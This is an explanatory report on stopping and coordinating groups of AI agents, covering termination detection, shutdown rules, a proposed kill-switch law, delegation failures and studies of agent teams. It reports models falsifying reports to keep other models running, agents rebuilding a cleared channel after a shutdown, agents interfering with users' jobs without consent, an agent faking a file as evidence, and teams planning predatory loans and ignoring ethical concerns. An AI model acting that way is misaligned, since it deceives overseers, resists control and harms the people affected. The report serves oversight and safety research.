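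In the shop's group, the twelve bottom agents signal to the four sub-agents above them, the sub-agents then signal to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator signals to the shop, which makes 17 signals for 17 hand-offs. The method still works if agents hand jobs sideways or in circles, or go back to work after a pause. The agents that are still busy always form a tree connected to the one that started the work, so the last signal cannot reach the starter while any of them is active. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the starter never receives the all-clear too early and always receives it within a bounded number of steps after the work ends.

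The proof assumes that machines follow the rules and keep running. If a bottom agent crashes, its signal never arrives, and the shop waits forever. Leases would help, since an agent without permissions can do no further harm even if it never reports back. An agent that signals too early is more dangerous, and in the peer-preservation experiments, models falsified reports to keep other models running. The software that runs the agents, rather than the models, should therefore send the signals.

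The method also has to be in place from the start, and it assumes that a single starter set off all the work. The July group had hundreds of separate starters, and its agents exchanged work through a message board where nobody counted the messages. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a method that an operator can begin at any time. It compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. Because the birds keep moving, photographs taken at slightly different moments may show the same bird twice or miss it.

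To avoid this, a machine that records its own state immediately sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections, before any further messages. A machine that receives its first marker records its own state and sends markers in the same way. On each of its other incoming connections, it then records the messages that arrive before that connection's marker, since these were in transit. In the example above, the snapshot would contain the database sub-agent's new job, whether it was still waiting to be sent, in transit, or already with the test sub-agent.

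A snapshot is slightly out of date by the time somebody assembles it. That doesn't matter for what Chandy and Lamport call a stable property, which stays true once it becomes true. Their first example is "the computation has terminated". If that is true in the snapshot, it is still true now. An operator can also use a snapshot as a consistent point to restart from.

The assumption that finished work stays finished does not always hold for today's agents. An agent can schedule a job for next Tuesday and then end, so a job can still be waiting to run when every agent is idle and no message is in transit. Zhu and Wang therefore count scheduled jobs, stored passwords and reservations, along with agents and messages, when checking whether a group has stopped. Their system reports that the group has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that there is not enough evidence to tell. It never concludes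 that a group has stopped just because the group has been silent, however long the silence lasts.

Sometimes the third answer is the only honest one, because an outside service that offers no way to check or block pending work can look the same whether or not a job is still waiting. Even a positive answer covers only the systems on the operator's list. Checking the listed versions would not have revealed the one that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

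### Deciding when to stop and when to restart

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show the alert is false. On 19 July, the rule would have called for a pause about five hours before OpenAI began stopping the runs, assuming the alert reached staff immediately.

The rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff recognised a genuine alert but let the run continue. The outcome would have depended on whether OpenAI rated the alert as severe, and the company is still writing the criteria for that rating.

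OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. With a delay that long, it hardly matters whether the shop's agents take 30 or 90 seconds to stop, but the difference would matter if the decision to stop them were automatic. OpenAI is working on ways to end a test when nobody answers an alert, and to halt all work of a given type or all work by a given type of agent. Its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

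False alarms become more disruptive when shutdown is automatic. Suppose each agent sets off a false alert once in 1,000 hours, and every alert stops the whole group. The shop's seventeen agents would stop about every two and a half days. A group of 1,200, the size of the one in July, would stop every 50 minutes. Somebody would soon raise the alert threshold or turn off the automatic shutdown.

Stopping only part of a group causes less disruption. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or an entire company account by blocking the credentials involved. The company says the stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it. A narrow stop is risky, though, if the agent has already passed its discoveries to other agents.

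Restarting also carries risks. OpenAI cleared the agents' message channel before resuming its tests in early July, but agents rebuilt it within a day. Even when agents don't misbehave, a restart can repeat work. Khan found that LangGraph resumes a paused step from its beginning, so any action in that step before the pause happens twice. A payment agent could therefore charge a customer twice. Three other frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

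It makes sense to let many people stop a group but only a few restart it, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a premature restart. OpenAI says its revised plan will make clear who can stop a group and who can restart it. Since the incident, the company has approved restarts one workload at a time, with conditions on network access, prompts, monitoring and review.

### A law and a chip

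Companies currently decide for themselves whether to build in a way to stop their models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require the largest companies to have one. It would apply to companies that offer others AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off particular users and shut the system down.

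After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. Serious incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, a loss of control over the system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would verify this by audit or inspection. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

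The bill covers parts of a coordinated shutdown fairly well. It would have the Secretary consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But it deals with models and the companies that sell them, and doesn't require anyone to trace a group's sub-agents or resolve its half-finished actions. Stopping a popular model would also stop every customer's agents along with the dangerous ones.

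Lawmakers cited the July incident in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), but the bill might not have applied to it. The bill excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, though they attacked real systems. The main model was also an internal one that OpenAI did not offer to customers.

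A power to stop AI systems can be misused. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Keeping the order in force makes sense in an emergency, when a delay could defeat its purpose, but it also means that a mistaken or politically motivated order could shut down a service for days before any court looked at it. Criminals could do similar damage by stealing a company's own stop controls, so the shop should protect its stop command at least as carefully as its payment system.

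In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. If the authorisation had to be renewed, the chips would stop working when it expired. Even an agent that had stolen every password in a company would still need a chip to run on. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they are not yet secure enough against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to cooperate to put the mechanism in every such chip.

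A chip can't easily distinguish the shop's agents from those of another customer on the same machine, so withdrawing its authorisation would stop both. It also wouldn't cancel a payment that an agent had already scheduled at the bank. Chip authorisation looks more useful as a last resort against a model that has escaped its developer's control than as an everyday way to stop a team of agents.

### When the agents belong to several companies

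If the shop's agents have handed work to agents at its bank and its courier, the shop can cancel the permissions it gave those outside agents but can't switch them off. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a contract under which withdrawing one agent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it, including those held by sub-agents. The contract would settle the legal status of anything an agent did after its authority was withdrawn, but the bank's systems would still have to recognise the cancellation and refuse the agent's requests.

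Agents that serve two companies at once are harder to deal with. Suppose one of the courier's agents plans deliveries for the shop and for a bookseller. Shutting it down would interrupt the bookseller's deliveries, but leaving it running might let it use the bookseller's permission to finish the shop's cancelled work. Zhu and Wang would let the agent continue only with work that the bookseller's permission covers by itself, and would require a record of the switch. That takes precise records of who authorised what, in a form that all the companies can check. If the courier can't supply them, the shop can block the agent from its own systems but can't confirm that the work has stopped.

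## What goes wrong when agents delegate to other agents?

When one agent delegates to another, the hand-off can lose the goal, the limits on it, the authority behind it, the evidence that anyone did the work, or the responsibility for the result. This can happen even when every agent does a reasonable job with what it received.

Suppose the online shop tells its orchestrator to refund customers whom the new software charged twice, and to ask the finance manager before refunding more than $200. The orchestrator tells the database sub-agent to refund duplicate payments and adds that large ones need approval. The sub-agent sends an agent below it a list of repeated payments, with a note that finance will review the large ones. The bottom agent refunds everything on the list, including a $900 payment and the second of two identical gifts that a customer had bought on purpose. It reports that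 it has finished, and the agents above pass this on. Nobody notices that 30 of the refunds failed because the cards had expired. When the finance manager asks who approved the $900 refund, the records show only that each agent followed instructions from the one above it.

### The goal and its limits

The reason for the refunds disappeared at the second hand-off, when the orchestrator mentioned duplicate payments but not the software that had caused them. At the third, the duplicate payments became a list of repeated payments, which included the second gift. Details can also go missing at the first hand-off, from the principal to an agent. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents for business customers, the model normally has to question a simulated customer to find out what they need. When the task description included the full specification instead, Claude Opus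 5 and Opus 4.8 both scored 6.8 to 19.8 percentage points higher, depending on the setup. The researchers did not test whether these gains exceeded the ordinary variation between builds.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in seven popular frameworks into fourteen types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports an early count in which about 42% of failures came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles, about 37% from breakdowns between agents, such as missing context or conflicting assumptions, and the rest from poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists later figures, which put breakdowns between agents at 32.3%. Failure to ask for clarification accounted for 6.8% of all failures, and ignoring another agent's input accounted for 1.9%. These percentages are shares of failures,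 so they don't show how often a hand-off goes wrong.

A limit can stay in the text and still lose its force, as the approval rule did when it became a note that finance would review large refunds. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this in 1,296 trials. In each, a reviewing agent correctly found that an action, such as sending a document outside the company, was forbidden until somebody resolved a problem, such as a missing approval. A model then wrote a hand-off, and another agent chose an action without seeing the full policy. The researchers varied how the model wrote the hand-off:

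| Hand-off | Limit weakened or lost | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| States the limit in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed over several steps, but keeps a fixed form | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Leaves the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Agents often acted safely despite a damaged hand-off, so a test that looked only at final actions would have missed much of the damage.

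The researchers then gave 64 of the hand-offs to two different agents each, which chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they added four facts to each hand-off: that the agent must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. Telling the agents to check for authorisation instead cut the rate to 1.6%, but it left the hand-off itself unrepaired, so an agent further down the chain could still make the mistake. The tasks were artificial, and several of the hand-offs were designed to put pressure on the limit, so the experiment is better evidence of how limits fail than of how often they fail in ordinary work.

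### Authority that nobody checks

Agents that receive a request from another agent tend to assume that someone has authorized it. Reid and colleagues say this is because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. This can lead to what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action gets an agent that has permission to do it. If the shop's web-page sub-agent can't issue refunds, it can ask the refund agent to issue one, and the refund agent will probably comply. The coordinator of July 2026 likewise handed out hundreds of assignments without authority from any principal.

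People in organisations have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking about them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that for today's models this zone covers almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. A slightly wrong request can therefore pass through every agent in a long chain unchallenged. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question. They also warn that people who receive too many such questions start approving them without reading, so an agent would have to judge which ambiguities matter. The proposal includes no experiments testing whether current models can do that.

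### Evidence that the work was done

In the refund example, each agent checked that it had done its own part, but none compared the result with what the shop had asked for. Reid and colleagues call this the task verification gap. They illustrate its effects with the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there were none.

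An orchestrator may also not learn that a delegated task has failed. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes an orchestrator that asks another model to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The second model can't open the page because the site blocks automated visitors. Unless it reports this explicitly, the orchestrator can't distinguish a blocked page from missing data, and may wrongly accept that the data doesn't exist. Poor evidence can also lead an orchestrator to trust delegated work too little. In the study, orchestrators placed less trust in research they had delegated, even when their instructions described the other model as a specialist.

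### How reliability falls along a chain

If each hand-off has an independent 98% chance of preserving everything important, the chance that every hand-off in a chain does so is about 90% for five hand-offs (0.98⁵) and about 82% for ten (0.98¹⁰). Each of the shop's chains has only three hand-offs, which gives 94%. But the whole group has seventeen, and the chance that all of them preserve everything important is only about 71%, the same as for a single chain of seventeen.

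The 98% figure is an assumption, but not an especially pessimistic one. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. That would be about 1.4% per interaction if each had damaged the same share, but the damage came from occasional severe errors. The test also measured repeated editing rather than messages between agents.

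The calculation also assumes that the agents fail independently, but copies of a single model tend to misread the same things. These shared errors can make a chain more reliable. In the extreme case where all ten agents misread the same 2% of instructions and no others, the chain would succeed 98% of the time instead of 82%.

However, shared errors make checking much less effective. Suppose an agent and its checker each get 10% of tasks wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of tasks. If they fail on the same tasks, both are wrong on 10%, and the checker adds nothing. Using a different model as the checker only partly solves this. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

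Errors near the start of a chain are particularly hard to undo. Reid and colleagues cite another study, of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the best single predictor of failure and later agents corrected few earlier mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found something similar in debates between agents. Of 3,211 failed debates, 94.9% included a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% a failure in how the group reached agreement. But 91.2% of 500 successful debates also contained at least one error. The main difference was whether the agents recovered, which was harder for teams built from a single model. Agents in a debate get several chances to correct one another, but an agent in a delegation chain may get only one, so recovery could be even harder in a chain.

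### Why alignment is not enough

So far, all the agents have worked for one principal. When several principals each have an agent, the outcome can be bad even if every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and receives perfect instructions. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this mathematically. In a delegation game, each of n principals has one agent. Only the agents act, but each outcome gives every agent and every principal their own payoff. An agent is aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, the same way its principal does.

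In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a slower beach road. The motorway is worth 6 and the beach road 2, but if both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 by the beach:

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

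Suppose the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. If one took the beach road, the average would be 4. The cars could take turns on the beach road, but that requires them to cooperate.

Sourbut and colleagues use four measures, each from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite. The payoffs are first put on a common scale, because multiplying all of somebody's payoffs by ten doesn't change what they prefer.
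- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to its best available payoff, given what the others do, on a scale that starts at its worst.
- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's average payoff. Agents with more at stake count for more.
- **Collective capability** is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible average the agents manage to close, after allowing for their individual mistakes.

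In the example, individual alignment and capability are both 1. With the scaling from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, collective alignment is about 0.35, because each car would rather have the motorway to itself. Collective capability is 0 if both cars take the motorway and 1 if they take turns.

The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose, on average, compared with their best possible outcome:

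loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from misalignment. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, m̂ᵢ is how much its principal has at stake, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences. The second term is the loss from the agents' failure to do well by their own standards. w₀ is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium between perfectly rational agents, w_ε is the worst average payoff that agents with these individual capabilities might reach, w\* is the best possible average payoff, and CC is collective capability. The factor r\* converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs. R is a remainder, which can be zero if the conversion rate is the same for every pair.

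For the two cars, the first term is zero and w_ε equals w₀. With no cooperation, the limit is therefore (1 − 0)(4 − 3) = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with two agents and two actions, principals lose almost everything they could have gained, even though their agents are perfectly aligned and rational. Making the agents' preferences nearly identical doesn't always prevent this. In some games, small mistakes by individual agents also turn an ideal outcome into nearly the worst one.

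Even perfect alignment, capability and cooperation don't guarantee the best average outcome for the principals. Suppose passenger 2 is on the way to hospital and has ten times as much at stake. The cars still have the right preferences, but they are indifferent between the two ways of sharing the roads because both give the cars an average of 4. If car 1 gets the motorway, the passengers receive 6 and 20, an average of 13. If car 2 gets it, they receive 2 and 60, an average of 31. So the agents also have to weigh the principals' interests correctly against one another.

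In experiments on small random games, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, perhaps because small games are easy to coordinate in. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from observed behaviour, so a developer might fix alignment problems and miss a failure of cooperation.

The theory covers interactions between the shop's agents and those of the bank and the courier. It doesn't model chains of delegation, because each principal has only one agent. It also counts only the principals' payoffs, so the sellers' agents that matched each other's prices in Anthropic's simulated market would score well for cooperation while their customers paid more.

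### Narrower permissions and signed records

A common remedy for lost authority is to narrow permissions as they pass down the chain. The shop could let the refund agent refund only the payments on a certain list, up to $200 each. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, notes that cryptography can prevent any later agent from widening a permission. But a model may still choose how wide the original permission is, and cryptography won't correct a poor choice.

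Delegation can also increase the total amount agents are allowed to spend, even when no sub-agent receives a higher limit than the orchestrator's. If the orchestrator may refund $5,000 and gives each of its four sub-agents the same limit, the sub-agents can together refund $20,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a remedy in which the system reserves every payment against a shared total before it issues a single-use credential.

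Narrowing permissions doesn't stop a confused deputy either, because the refund agent needs permission to issue refunds. Reid and colleagues recommend checking that the principal has approved the request before every sensitive action. The web-page sub-agent's request would then fail, even though the refund agent could carry it out.

Such a check needs a trustworthy record of who authorised what. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says an outside party, such as the shop's bank, should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the agent has permission for the action. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the permission is a credential signed by the agent's human owner. It names one agent, expires at a set time, and can be withdrawn earlier. Google's payment protocol for agents goes further by tying the user's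 signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. Under such a rule, the payment system would have refused the $900 refund because the finance manager had not signed for it.

A signature can't show that the person who signed understood the request. If the finance manager had signed the whole list of duplicates, the refund for the second gift would have been validly authorised.

Signed records are even weaker as evidence of the work an agent did. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent check the agent below it and pass up a signed report, so that the principal doesn't have to inspect the whole chain. The principal then relies on each agent to check the next one well and report honestly. In the peer-preservation experiments, models gave false reports to protect other models. A signature would only have proved which model wrote each report.

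### Checks at each hand-off, and shorter chains

A check at each hand-off can catch errors before they spread. If it catches 90% of unfaithful hand-offs and the agents then correct them, the failure rate per hand-off falls from 2% to 0.2%, and ten in a row succeed about 98% of the time instead of 82%. If the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the agents and catches only half of the unfaithful hand-offs, ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time.

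The simplest check is a form with required fields. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request as ordinary text, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty field for the departure airport would have prompted a question. Sun and colleagues also found that compressed hand-offs that kept a fixed form led to no forbidden actions. But a form preserves only the information its designer thought to ask for, and designers can easily forget to ask why the customer wants something.

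Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it into smaller tasks until that is possible. This works well for code with good tests. It is more awkward for other work, because every split adds hand-offs. Checking each part also can't catch failures that appear only when the parts are combined, as when three separate actions together exposed the shop's customer records. The shop still needs a person, or a model that has seen the full original request, to check the final result against that request.

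Another option is to limit the depth of the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists this as one of several ways to restrict delegation, such as requiring several principals to approve a permission. If the shop removed its four sub-agents and the orchestrator delegated directly to the twelve agents at the bottom, each chain would have two hand-offs instead of three. The chance that all hand-offs in the group were faithful would rise from 71% to 77%. But the orchestrator would have to supervise twelve agents instead of four, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that AI orchestrators, like human managers, can supervise only a limited number well. A depth limit is therefore most useful as a safeguard against runaway delegation. For everyday errors, the shop would probably gain more by checking the first hand-off carefully, since every other agent depends on it.

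### Who is liable when agents come from different companies

Suppose the shop's orchestrator passes the refunds to an agent from the bank, which uses an agent from a payment company, and a customer loses money. Tomašev and colleagues would let liability follow the contracts, so the shop would claim from the bank, and the bank from the payment company. They would also place "liability firebreaks" along the chain, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. In practice, a company would have to accept the liability on its agent's behalf. The scheme could work well between companies that have contracts, but the customer may have no contract with the company that made the mistake.

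The general law doesn't settle the matter either, according to Srinivasan (2026), a law student writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But it doesn't specify how to divide the blame among three companies whose systems interacted. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers, but a deployer may not know which agents its own agent called on.

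Older legal doctrines have similar problems. Product liability can treat the maker of a finished product differently from the makers of its parts, but here an agent chose the parts while it was working. An employer is liable for what its employees do on the job, but this assumes that a court can trace the action back to whoever authorised it. Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly responsible, but Srinivasan argues that this requires records of what passed between the agents, and most systems don't keep them.

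She proposes that regulators require a log of every hand-off and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. That would help when one agent made a clear mistake. But Reid and colleagues point out that some harms have no decisive step, because they result from many actions that were each reasonable. In those cases, even a perfect log wouldn't reveal a culprit, so the law also needs a rule for dividing the cost.

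Srinivasan lists three possible rules, with quite different results for the customer. Suppose the loss is $10,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the payment company, which has gone bankrupt. If each company pays only for its own share, the customer may recover just $5,000. Under joint and several liability, the customer can claim the full amount from the shop or the bank. The third rule would presume the orchestrator's developer is responsible unless it can show otherwise. That would give the developer a strong reason to keep good logs and choose partners carefully, but it might lead developers to block agents from small companies that couldn't repay them.

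## Why can a team of safe agents behave worse than one agent?

When several agents share a job, each may do its own part well while none checks whether the whole result is safe. In simulations, teams of Claude models proposed predatory loans and wrote software that would have left most sepsis patients untreated. A single agent running on the same model did much better. The difference varies widely between models and tasks, and sometimes disappears.

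### A consultancy and a software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

Ten of the tasks were requests to a simulated consultancy, each based on a major case a US federal agency had brought against companies. Managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the proposal. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told the single agent about these roles and asked it to imagine the discussion before writing.

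In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coders, who approved one another's work. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without spending too much.

An AI judge gave each proposal a business score, using a rubric for consulting competitions that covers criteria such as innovation and cost savings. It also gave each an ethics score, using eight principles, such as dignity and non-discrimination, that the researchers adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. For the programs, the researchers ran the code on new data and measured either views and misinformation or cost and missed sepsis cases, depending on the program. They converted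 every score to a scale from 0 to 1.

In one task, a regional bank asks how to earn more from consumer loans and describes its most profitable groups of customers. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them because that would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and giving them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, and planned how to minimise regulators' attention. Shen and colleagues report in a blog summary of the same title that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

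The other tasks showed the same pattern on average, though usually less strongly. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than single agents on ethics, by 0.48 in the consultancy, 0.15 in the sepsis task and 0.14 in the news task. The teams' business scores were higher in all three.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the consultancy gap shrank only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the judge's original seven-point scale. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. People gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI judge. The judge overstated the difference somewhat, but people also rated teams lower.

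The transcripts suggest two causes. One is that agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, rarely considered what the client would do with their work. The other is that when agents raised ethical concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the concerns and eventually stopped writing to them. The programmers were more deferential. In one run of the news task, a programmer devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second programmer to approve it. The second approved it, despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

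Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different chains of command, and found that the team's structure made little difference to the scores. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more.

### Diffusion of responsibility

In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether something similar happens in teams of agents. They repeated the two programming tasks with one project manager and eight coders, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

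In the sepsis task, 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. They could not meet both, so they had to decide which to sacrifice. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

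With all five models, teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was about 1 percentage point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1, but 35 with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. An operator can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability, or even from the same team's results on another task.

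To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it miss sick patients, or then tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents did. In a team, an agent that noticed the harm might ignore it, argue that it did not need fixing, or say that another agent should fix it.

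Averaged over the five models, single agents caught more cases than teams by 24 percentage points. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs with similar testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the gap fell to 4 points. These behaviours statistically account for about 84% of the gap. They may not have caused all of it, because the researchers assigned the team designs at random but could only observe the behaviours. The AI model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, though it had to support every label with a quotation.

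The same behaviours explain much less of the gap in the news task, about 16%, and even that may be due to chance. Agents in ordinary teams noticed the misinformation in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for the harm in the sepsis task. They may have noticed it too rarely for their reactions to make much difference.

A coding agent that works only on its assigned part is following instructions, and one that rewrites everyone else's code can also cause harm. The agents that together exposed the online shop's customer records had each stayed within a plausible assignment. To prevent such failures, someone has to be made responsible for the combined result.

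### What helped the teams

Srinivasan and colleagues first tried fixes that a human manager might use. They gave the team a group chat, or had each coder's work reviewed by a separate reviewer, by the other coders or by the project manager. They tried each arrangement again with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these changes reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

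The earlier study suggests that reviews likely failed because reviewers mostly ran existing tests and approved the work, so a review could look like an extra check without being one. The group chat raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 54 percentage points with Mythos Preview, but lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6.

Two other changes did more. In one, the project manager named a coder as safety lead, with the job of making sure that the finished system met the safety goal and the power to change any file. In the other, the project manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average change from an ordinary team, in percentage points:

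| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (could be chance) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Adding only a lead brought the team level with a single agent on the sepsis task, on average, but barely helped on the news task. The document hardly changed how often the agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own part. That may be why the lead and the document worked best together.

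With both measures, teams did at least as well as a single agent on the sepsis task for four of the five models, but scored 7 points lower with the fifth, Opus 4.7. On the news task, teams were still 8 points behind a single agent with Opus 4.6 and came within about 4 points with the other models. For the online shop, this would mean writing down before work starts that customer data must stay private, and having one agent try out the whole payment system with that in mind.

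### One agent for each user

The agents in these teams all worked for one client. Paliskara and colleagues instead gave each user a separate agent and compared the group with a single agent that received everyone's requests. They measured how much the group achieved rather than how ethically it behaved. The groups often failed because no agent looked after the interests of the whole group.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a token budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a group of separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Larger groups also had more idle members. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents were active in groups of four, but only 25% were in groups of sixteen.

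By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so an operator who judged the group by its output would reward the interference.

In a second setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. When each patient's information arrived in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's teams succeeded for 93% of patients and its coordinator for 97%. When the information arrived over several calls, the teams fell to 57% but the coordinator only to 93%. In 57% of the cases that Opus 5's teams failed when information arrived over several calls, the agent handling the patient had all the relevant facts and still did not book a suitable appointment, so missing information was not the main problem. Opus 5's teams did better when their agents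 could not message one another directly, succeeding in 81% of cases instead of 70%.

In the remaining settings, programmers competed to get their changes into a software release, and groups of people shared a food order or a booking. Opus 5's teams achieved 81% of the best possible value of the release, while its coordinator achieved 92%. In the orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

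A team lead helped with the token budget. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. In the software release, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead if they all knew the order of priority. In the clinic, stricter instructions for booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, though the coordinator did not get those instructions. The teams mostly seem to have lacked a clear rule about what came first, and a lead is one way to provide it.

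Copies of one model can also waste a shared resource by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that chose between two services. A group could complete all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. With two of the models tested, groups did markedly better when each agent received its own random number than when all nine received the same one, although the overall split between the services was about the same in both cases. A lead agent could also divide the work, but giving each agent a random number uses fewer resources and keeps working if the lead fails.

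### OpenAI's training changes

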